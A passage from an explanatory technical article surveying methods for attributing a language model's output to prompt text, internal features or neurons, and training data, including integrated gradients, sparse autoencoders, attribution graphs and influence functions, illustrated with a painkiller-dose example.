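*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) estimates Shapley values from random subsets of the prompt. Like MExGen, it works from coarse to fine, scoring documents, then the sentences of the important documents, then the words of the important sentences. Ordinary Shapley methods need a fixed list of possible outputs, which free text doesn't have. TextGenSHAP instead treats units of the prompt as voters and the possible answers as candidates. It lets the model answer each altered prompt and credits a unit when its presence raises an answer's probability.

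Most altered prompts lead to an answer the model has already given, so TextGenSHAP keeps a tree of all earlier answers and checks in a single pass whether the model would produce one of them again. It generates word by word only when the answer is new. Enouen and colleagues report that this and other shortcuts cut the time from hours to minutes for token scores, and to seconds for document scores.

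PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP library, divides the prompt into spans of tokens by its own rules and gives every token in a span the same score. It produces a separate set of scores for each output token, so the researchers had to add the sets together to compare it with MExGen.

| Method | Units | Change to the prompt | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Sentences, then phrases or words | Drops one to three units | Text output is enough |
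| ContextCite | One level, usually sentences | Drops about half the units | Probability of the original answer |
| TextGenSHAP | Documents, then sentences, then words | Replaces random subsets with padding | Output probabilities and control over decoding |
| PartitionSHAP | Spans chosen by the algorithm | Alters larger blocks than MExGen | Text output is enough |

For a developer who uses the model through a commercial service, the choice of method usually depends on what the service returns. If it returns only text, ContextCite and TextGenSHAP can't be used. If it returns probabilities and the prompt is long, ContextCite is a strong choice because it needs only 32 runs. Those runs only rank sentences, however, so finding the figure "4,000 mg" inside a sentence requires a second level of attribution within that sentence.

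### Integrated gradients

A developer who has the model's weights can use gradients instead of removing text from the prompt. The gradient of the output with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every token. However, gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes. If a prompt contains two copies of a warning and either is enough to produce the answer, slightly changing one copy has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

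*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline, an input that is supposed to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input, adding up the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the output number, such as the logit of "8". x_i is one of the numbers in the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and x′_i is its value in the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the prompt. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen points, then adds up the results for the numbers in each token's vector.

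A small example shows what averaging over the path adds. Let F be the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a and b stand for the two copies of the warning. Both are 1 in the prompt and 0 in the baseline. At the prompt, a + b is 2, so small changes to a or b leave F at 1 and both gradients are zero. But during the first half of the path from the baseline, a + b is below 1 and both gradients are 1. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 over the whole path, and each copy gets a score of 0.5.

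The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between F at the prompt and F at the baseline. With the exact integral, the scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that completeness also holds for curved paths from baseline to input. The straight line is therefore one choice of path, and a different path can divide the same total differently.

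The amount of computation integrated gradients needs depends on the number of points along the path, not the number of units. With 50 points, the program runs 50 forward and 50 backward passes whether it scores 40 sentences or 800 words. This makes the method a good choice for word-level scores on long prompts if the computer has enough memory for the backward passes.

### Attention weights and learned predictions

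Most language models also compute attention weights, which look like a ready-made attribution. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. The model computes these weights anyway, and many tools average them over all heads and display the result.

Such averages are unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, they were nearly as accurate as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Earlier research had found that one can often change attention weights considerably with little effect on the output. Part of the reason is that attention heads have different functions. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head in layer 19 concentrated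 on the three field-goal distances in the game report, while a head in layer 6 concentrated on apparently unrelated words.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · a_ℓh(s)

where a_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to unit s while the model writes the answer, and θ_ℓh is that head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, the program takes 2,000 examples, hides random halves of the input 32 times for each, and adjusts θ until the scores predict the changes in the answer's probability. After that it needs no more altered prompts for that model.

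Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. A method like ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per answer for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers. Once AT2 is trained, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand, and that coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. For a company that answers thousands of questions about leaflets every day, AT2 is probably the most practical way to attribute each answer. For one puzzling answer, removing text directly takes less compute and doesn't rely on a prediction.

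*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. It trains one weight per head to predict the effect of hiding image regions, again with 32 random masks per training example.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing tokens without training on examples. The method gives each token a suppression level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed) and treats the output as a smooth function of all the levels. A backward pass computes the exact immediate effect of raising each level. Derivatives along random combinations of levels are then used to estimate how each effect changes as suppression increases. For the few tokens with the least certain estimates, the method removes the token and measures the effect directly.

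The number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. It is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error roughly doubles the number of runs. Provably, no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-order effects of turning the dials shrink fast enough. Llama-3.2-1B showed signs of stability, and the method was tested on it with a small retrieval task, but whether stability holds for large models is an open question. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, even an accurate estimate will still give two copies of the same warning a score of zero each.

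### What to put in place of the missing text

Every method that removes or suppresses text compares the prompt with some alternative, and the score depends on that alternative as much as on the text. For example, dropping "not" from "Do not take more than 6 caplets" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. The score for "not" then measures the effect of changing a limit into an instruction to exceed it, rather than the effect of removing the limit.

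Dropping "6" leaves "Do not take more than caplets", which is ungrammatical, and the odd wording may itself affect the output. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients suggested the zero vector as a baseline for text, by analogy with a black image. A zero vector is an even stranger input, because language models aren't trained with one in place of a word and so haven't learned to treat it as missing information. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for this reason that the altered input should resemble the model's training data.

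Experiments on images suggest that the choice of replacement matters a great deal. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examined a standard test that deletes the top-scoring parts of an image and measures how far the output falls. The results varied greatly depending on what replaced the deleted parts. Filling the gaps with realistic content from an image-generating model did not solve the problem.

One way to reduce this problem is to remove larger pieces. A label with one sentence missing still reads like a label, so sentence scores suffer less than word scores. This is a reason to start with sentences even when compute is not a concern. Removing few pieces at a time also helps, which favors C-LIME over ContextCite. But ContextCite can detect redundant evidence because it removes a random half of the pieces at a time, so no setting is best for both keeping the prompt natural and detecting redundancy.

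A second reply is to replace the missing word with a plausible one. The MExGen researchers used the language model BERT to fill the gaps but found no measurable benefit over leaving them empty. This is unsurprising when the missing word is a dose, because BERT might well replace "6" with "8", and the score would then reflect the difference between two doses instead of the effect of removing the dose.

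Other methods insert a special token. TextGenSHAP uses the padding token that programs add to make texts equally long. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and maintains that this removes their meaning without creating an unnatural input. That is plausible for a model that saw such tokens throughout its training, but doubtful for an ordinary model that predicts the next token. Madsen and colleagues argue that next-token models have no trained baseline. Their own model learned from text with masked words, so its mask token represents missing information.

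A program with access to the network can also leave the text in place and block attention to it, as AT2 does. The remaining words keep their positions, and the prompt contains no broken sentences. However, the model did not train with blocked words either. Liaw and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on how to suppress a token gradually. They weakened the attention scores because this seemed compatible with the stability they needed, and they warn that other methods may not be.

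Until there is an agreed baseline, a developer can at least check whether the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. If the liver warning scores highest whether the program deletes it, blocks attention to it or replaces it with a neutral sentence of similar length, the finding probably reflects how the model used the warning. If the ranking changes with the method, the scores reflect the method as much as the prompt.

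## Tracing an output to concepts inside the model

Scores on the prompt may show that the answer "8" depends on the liver warning, but not whether the model divided 4,000 by 500 or completed a familiar phrase. To find out, a developer has to examine the hidden states the model computed between processing the warning and generating the number. A person can't read hidden states directly, so the program has to express them in terms of concepts and then calculate how much each concept contributed to the output.

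### Reading a concept off with a probe

A linear probe tests for one concept chosen in advance. If the concept is a maximum daily dose, the developer collects texts that state one and similar texts that don't, runs the model on both, and records the hidden states at one layer. Subtracting the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first gives a direction, v. For a new hidden state h, a high value of h · v suggests that the concept is present.

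Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a three-neuron model where the average state for cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. A new state of [1, 0.2, 0.4] scores 0.94 along that direction, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.035. Other probes train a small classifier to find the direction that best separates the two groups.

Madsen and colleagues object that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use. After processing the painkiller label, the model probably also represents the text's language and the manufacturer's name. A probe could find both, even if neither affects the dose the model gives.

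Researchers can test whether a direction matters by steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden state and observing the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push into three factors. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is approximately

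Δ ≈ σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · corr_p(r, Jv)

where Jv is the change that the push causes in each token's logit. The standard deviation σ_p and the correlation corr_p run over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

σ_p(Jv) is the capacity, or how strongly the push affects the output at all. Shafran and Geva found that in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions of the hidden state. Those directions changed with the text.

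σ_p(r) is the responsiveness. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.03 when q is 0.1%. The same push therefore has about 16 times less effect on a concept that the context makes very unlikely. The correlation is the alignment, and when it is negative, pushing along a concept's direction makes the concept less likely.

Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Shafran and Geva then restricted their probes to directions with high capacity. These "causal probes" improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and were only 3% less accurate at detecting the concept. The objection to probes therefore holds for many ordinary ones, but restricting them to high-capacity directions partly addresses it.

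### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only a concept that someone chose in advance. If the model wrote "8" because the label resembled a British leaflet, the developer would have to suspect this before training a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of features from the hidden states, without predefined concepts.

The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and activating only a few at a time. The SAE computes

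z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Σ_j z_j d_j + b

Here z_j is the activation of feature j, and d_j is its direction. The encoder weights W_enc and the offsets b_enc and b are learned. The function f sets most activations to zero, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

so the SAE has to reconstruct the hidden state accurately while keeping the activations small and few. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of dimensions in its hidden state, with between 80 and 320 features active per token.

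The features come without names, so researchers often label them by showing a language model the passages that activate each feature most strongly and asking for a description. To check a description, Korznikov and colleagues had another copy of the model use it to distinguish 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Even a good label can mislead. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might also activate on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that features may also duplicate or absorb one another. Duplication splits the credit for one concept between two features. In absorption, a specific feature such as "Tylenol" may activate in place of the general "painkillers" feature, which then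 stays inactive on some texts that are plainly about painkillers.

A more basic objection is that the training objective does not define a human concept. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to supply a definition in *Concept Component Analysis*. They treat concepts as unobserved variables behind the text, such as its topic or tense, and prove that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of the log probabilities of those variables given the text. Their method tries to recover these log probabilities, but it applies the sparsity penalty to the probabilities themselves, because a log probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present. The proof assumes that the text almost completely determines the concepts. This may hold for the language of a label, but it is less plausible for something ambiguous like an author's intention.

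### From a feature to the output

Once an SAE has rewritten the last hidden state as a sum of features, the logit h · W_y splits into the same sum:

ℓ_y = Σ_j z_j (d_j · W_y) + b · W_y + e · W_y

where e = h − ĥ is the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Each feature's contribution is its activation times the match between its direction and the token's output weights, W_y.

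Suppose the hidden state has only two dimensions and two features are active. The first, labeled "4,000 mg a day", has activation 3 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The second, labeled "limit for this product", has activation 1 and direction (1, 0). The output weights are (1, 2) for "8" and (2, 0.5) for "6".

| Feature | Contribution to "8" | Contribution to "6" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 mg a day | 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 | 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 | +1.8 |
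| Limit for this product | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 1 × 2.0 = 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 7.6 | 6.8 | +0.8 |

The logit of "8" is 0.8 higher than that of "6", which makes "8" about 2.2 times as probable. Without the first feature, "6" would lead by 1.0. The table also shows why the contrast matters. The product limit adds 1.0 to the logit of "8", the wrong answer, but it adds more to "6", so overall it counts against "8".

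If the actual hidden state is (3.0, 2.4) but the two features add up to (2.8, 2.4), the missing 0.2 in the first dimension adds 0.2 to the logit for "8" and 0.4 to the logit for "6". This reduces the lead of "8" over "6" to 0.6 and leaves a residual of −0.2 that belongs to no feature. Most models also rescale the hidden state just before computing the logits, so the sum is exact only if the program holds the scaling factor fixed.

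### Features in earlier layers

Features in earlier layers affect the output through everything the later layers compute, so their directions can't simply be multiplied by the output weights. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, introduced GradSAE, which estimates how much the output would fall if a feature's activation were zero:

influence of j ≈ z_j · ∂ℓ_y/∂z_j

One backward pass gives this derivative for every feature. In the last layer, the derivative equals d_j · W_y, so the formula reduces to the one in the previous section. GradSAE averages the result over the prompt's tokens and keeps only features with a positive influence.

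Shu and colleagues tested GradSAE on questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly. They removed the top features in layer 9, chosen either by activation alone or by GradSAE, and counted how many answers still exactly matched the correct one.

| Features removed | Chosen by activation | Chosen by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
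| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Removing the lowest-scoring features had almost no effect. A strongly active feature may therefore contribute little to the answer, which is a good reason not to explain an output by listing the most active features.

Steering worked much less well. The researchers replaced a question's top ten features with those from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the other question. The model gave the other question's exact answer 8.0% of the time with GradSAE's features and 4.6% with the most active ones. On a score that also gives credit for partial matches, the results were 10.2% and 6.7%. Replacing more features made the results worse because the output began to break down. A feature can evidently be necessary for an answer without being enough to produce it.

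Part of the difficulty may be that features overlap. In the two-feature example, the directions have a dot product of 0.6, so raising the activation of "4,000 mg a day" by 1 also moves the hidden state 0.6 along the direction of "limit for this product". Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduced this interference by penalizing overlaps between the SAE's directions and then fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B with the SAE inside it. In one test on an arithmetic problem, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still solved the problem. However, this procedure changes the model, so it can't explain an answer the original model has already given.

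### Attribution graphs

Unlike GradSAE, an attribution graph shows how the features in a layer became active. It links the prompt's tokens to features, features to later features, and these to the output. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* described the technique in March 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published two papers on it.

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a typical language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. MLPs are difficult to trace because their neurons respond nonlinearly. The program therefore replaces them with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. It also freezes the attention weights at the values they had when the original model read the prompt. With both changes in place, the direct effect of one feature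 on a later one is a simple product:

effect of i on j = z_i · w_ij

where w_ij is the combined weight of the direct paths between them. The program computes these effects for all pairs, adds error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and removes the connections that have little influence on the output.

For the painkiller, such a graph could distinguish between the two explanations that prompt scores left open. If the model divided, paths from "4,000" and "500" should meet at features related to division. If it completed a memorized phrase, the main paths should run from "acetaminophen" and "24 hours" to "8" without passing through those features.

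Anthropic's researchers used the technique to study how Claude continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The features showed that the model was already representing possible rhymes at the line break, although the researchers had expected it to choose one only at the end of the new line. A prompt attribution would have correctly linked "rabbit" to "grab it", but it would not have shown when the model selected the word.

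The graph describes a modified copy of the model, so researchers need to check it by changing features in the original and observing the output. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph also can't show why a head attended to one token instead of another. This could matter for the label, where the model's mistake may have been to attend to the liver warning at all.

### Learning which components matter

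As with parts of a prompt, testing a model's components one by one or in combination takes many runs, while gradients require less computation but are less reliable. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the scores directly.

Their method compares pairs of prompts with different answers. One prompt might be the original painkiller label and the other a copy that gives the danger threshold as 3,000 mg, so that dividing by 500 would give "6". The program runs the model on the original prompt but blends each component's value with its value from the altered prompt:

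α · (original value) + (1 − α) · (value from the altered prompt)

A component with α = 1 works normally, and one with α = 0 behaves as if the model had read the altered prompt. At each training step, the program draws a random budget k and sets

α_i = σ(s_i + c_k)

where s_i is the score of component i, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c_k is a constant chosen so that the α values add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives α values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, while a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every α rises with the budget, so the sets of preserved components are nested like Matryoshka dolls.

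The program then adjusts the scores to minimize the expected loss over all budgets:

min_s E_k [ loss(model with α = σ(s + c_k)) ]

The loss is low when the model still favors the original answer. A component therefore gets a high score if preserving it helps keep the loss low even on a small budget. Earlier methods of this kind, known as mask learning, train a separate set of masks for each budget, which took about 50 times as much computation in these experiments.

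Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of models and tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It ranked first with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is based on how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains when only the top-ranked components work normally. It can exceed 1 because some components reduce that preference. For example, if the full model favors "8" by 1, the model with every component altered favors "6" by 1, and the model with only the selected components working normally favors "8" by 3, the score is (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2.

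The researchers point out that this metric favors large subsets, so the lead of 5.6 to 1.95 is weak evidence that the method finds small ones. They therefore added a measure that rewards small subsets that preserve the answer. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and was slightly behind for others. It beat integrated gradients when the researchers drew small budgets more often during training.

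The method can also score weights by blending a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reverting 1% of the weights removed one trained behavior while mostly preserving the model's other abilities.

The scores apply to a task represented by many pairs of prompts, so they can't explain a single wrong dose unless the developer can write many similar cases. A high-scoring component also may not correspond to any concept. The researchers applied the method to SAE features, which have descriptions, but the explanation then also depends on the quality of the SAE.

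### Do the features belong to the model?

SAEs trained on the same hidden states with different random seeds can learn substantially different features. If a feature for "4,000 mg a day" appears in one SAE's dictionary but not in another's, its measured contribution to the answer may reflect the dictionary more than the model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that separate training runs on unlimited data should learn approximately the same features, apart from their order and sign, and calls this a bare minimum for high-stakes uses.

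*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) partly answers this objection by showing that the features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the hidden states and predict the next token. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings. The researchers also built SAEs from features that recurred across runs, and found that greater stability was associated with better reconstruction. A developer can apply this by training several SAEs and relying only on concepts that appear in most of them.

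Korznikov and colleagues raised a more serious doubt by testing whether SAEs recover features that are known to exist. They created artificial hidden states from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variation in the hidden states but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, so they might miss a concept like a British dose limit.

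The researchers then trained SAEs on real models while restricting what they could learn. In the soft-frozen version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on the clarity of their descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

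This result is less damaging to SAEs than it first appears. The soft-frozen directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could come from training. When the directions were completely frozen, the SAE still matched an ordinary one at detecting concepts, scoring 0.70 in one comparison. But it explained only 58% of the variation, compared with 85%, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. Training the directions evidently helps, although several popular tests barely detect the difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

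*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) proposes a way to check sparse autoencoder (SAE) benchmarks. It uses artificial data with known features to compare trained SAEs with deliberately damaged ones and a perfect dictionary. A reliable benchmark should rank the perfect dictionary first and the damaged SAEs last.

These results matter for attribution because the formula that splits a logit into features works for any dictionary, even a random one. The contributions and the residual always add up to the logit, so a correct sum is no evidence that the model computes with those features. Better evidence would be that a feature recurs across seeds and that removing it from the original model changes the answer as predicted.

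### Back to single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that many such neurons are less mixed than they look. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped contours, including those of flames and fox faces. A neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", which are connected because "iy" is part of "diy", the abbreviation of "do it yourself".

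In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For the much older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in 2023 but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

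Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that some of the examples still mix concepts. Nanda also doubts that understanding what a neuron usually does guarantees a complete account, since it may do something else in combination with other neurons.

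Other research supports a return to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features, and used neurons to trace the computation behind a model's outputs.

For attribution, neurons have two practical advantages. They are part of the model, so they don't change with the seed of a separately trained dictionary. An MLP's output is also exactly the sum of its neurons' activations times their output directions, plus a fixed offset, so there is no reconstruction error. The formula for an SAE feature's direct contribution to "8" also works for a last-layer neuron. But interpreting the score still requires a correct description of the neuron, and a neuron whose main function concerns daily limits could have contributed to "8" through a minor function.

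## Tracing an output to training data

An attribution graph may show that the model wrote "8" by completing a memorized phrase, but it doesn't show where the phrase came from. To fix the training data, the developer has to find, among what may be billions of documents, the ones that connected acetaminophen with 8 tablets a day.

Methods for searching the training data have three aims. Influence methods estimate how the output would differ if a document had been left out of training, for example whether the model would still have written "8" without the Boots leaflet. Text matching finds passages the model may have copied. Similarity search finds passages whose vectors are close to that of the prompt or the answer, usually because they share its topic or meaning.

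One leaflet might come first in all three searches, but this isn't guaranteed. If thousands of pages give the British limit, a leaflet with exactly the model's wording may have had almost no influence, because the model would have learned the limit without it. A page that never mentions a daily limit may have had more influence, for instance if the model learned from it that "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" are the same drug.

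### The influence function

Retraining a model without a document measures that document's influence, but this takes one training run per document, which is impractical for a large model. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the result using the model already trained. They do this by estimating how the model would respond to a slight change in the document's weight in training. *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning for language models.

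Let L_j(θ) be the loss on training example j when the model's weights are θ, and let n be the number of examples. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Now give example i a small extra weight ε:

θ*(ε) = argmin_θ [ (1/n) Σ_j L_j(θ) + ε L_i(θ) ]

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ε = −1/n example i cancels out completely.

The next step is to see how the optimum moves. At a minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A small change in ε tilts the loss, and the weights have to shift until the slope is zero again. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian H records as a table of second derivatives:

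dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L_i

where ∇L_i is the gradient of the loss on example i.

The last step is to see how the output moves. Let f be the number that stands for the output, such as the log probability of "8" or its lead over "6". Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of f gives the change in f. Setting ε to −1/n then gives the estimated contribution of example i, meaning f with the example minus f without it:

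influence(i) = −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L_i

A positive score means that the example supported the output. A negative one means that the output would be more likely without it.

A toy model with one weight illustrates the formula. Suppose the weight is the model's guess at the daily limit, four leaflets give limits of 6, 6, 6 and 8, and the loss is half the squared error. The best weight is the average, 6.5. For the leaflet that gives 8, the gradient is 6.5 − 8 = −1.5. The curvature is 1 and the output is the weight itself, so the influence is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Retraining without that leaflet would give 6, so its true contribution is 0.5. The influence estimate is too low because it extends a slope measured with all four leaflets present. With 1,000 leaflets, the error would be about 0.1%.

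### Three ways around the Hessian

The two gradients in the formula take one backward pass each. The Hessian is the hardest part to compute because it has a row and a column for every parameter, and the formula uses its inverse. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take up 128 billion gigabytes at two bytes each.

Leaving the Hessian out changes the result because the effect of removing an example depends on how steeply the loss curves. In steeply curved directions, the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing one barely moves them, while the same gradient moves them much further in a flat direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, equal gradients count 100 times as much in the flatter direction. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs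 through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) explains that researchers deal with this by using the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and adding a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

**Kronecker-factored curvature**, or K-FAC, makes the matrix smaller. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets a matrix of its own. Within a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient δ at its output. K-FAC treats these two as independent, which splits the layer's curvature into two small matrices:

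G_layer ≈ E[a aᵀ] ⊗ E[δ δᵀ]

E stands for an average over the training text, and ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about 280 trillion entries, but the two factors together have only 34 million. A program can invert each factor separately. A refined version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along them.

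**Gradient projection** reduces the space needed to store gradients. Each training example has a gradient as large as the model, which is 16 GB for 8 billion parameters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) avoids storing these for Llama-3.1-8B by projecting them all into the same small space before any further computation. Its projection method, LoGra, multiplies a layer's gradient matrix by a narrow matrix on each side. This could turn a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient into a 32 × 32 one, with 1,024 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The formula uses dot products between gradients, which stay roughly the same if the narrow matrices are random.

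*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the result further by storing each small matrix as the product of two vectors. In the version that *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses, this takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. Heo and colleagues choose the directions from the data and keep only the sign of each coordinate, with one scale factor per linear layer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces an example's gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. The training gradients don't depend on the output being explained, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every later output.

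**Gradient similarity** leaves out the curvature. If f is the log probability of the output, the score is the dot product of two loss gradients, one for the training example and one for the output. The score is positive if a training step on the example would make the output more likely. TracIn, an early method of this kind, sums these products over several training checkpoints.

The saving reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 model, by how well their scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on parts of the data. With the same amount of storage, gradient similarity reached a rank correlation of 0.06, and LoGra, which uses curvature, reached 0.31. EK-FAC with uncompressed gradients did best at 0.39, but it took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, compared with three and a half minutes for LoGra.

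### The largest models so far

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced a method called TrackStar, still describes the largest complete search of pretraining data among these methods. The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens of web text, and TrackStar scored all 365 million passages for each query. Earlier projects first chose candidates by keyword search, so they never scored influential documents that used different wording.

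Later studies traced the outputs of larger models, but to smaller sets of training data. Li and colleagues scored 3.8 million examples for the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus-70B. The stored gradients took about 1,300 GB, and a batch of 1,000 queries took 14 minutes. Heo and colleagues studied versions of the open model OLMo 2 with up to 32 billion parameters. Both studies used examples from fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. Tracing an output to these examples can explain why a model adopts a certain tone, but it may miss the source of a fact such as the British dose limit, which the model probably learned in pretraining.

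The 160 billion tokens are only about 1% of the 15 trillion on which Llama 3.1 405B trained. Searching the full 15 trillion would take a lot of computing but would be feasible. Heo and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second on one GPU to process an example for the 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 365 million examples would take 1,000 GPUs about a day, and their compressed gradients would fill some 42 terabytes. The 15-trillion-token corpus is 94 times larger and would take the same GPUs about three months. These figures assume passages of similar length and cover only computing time and storage. Li and colleagues leave the accuracy of influence estimates at pretraining scale to future work.

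### DABGO

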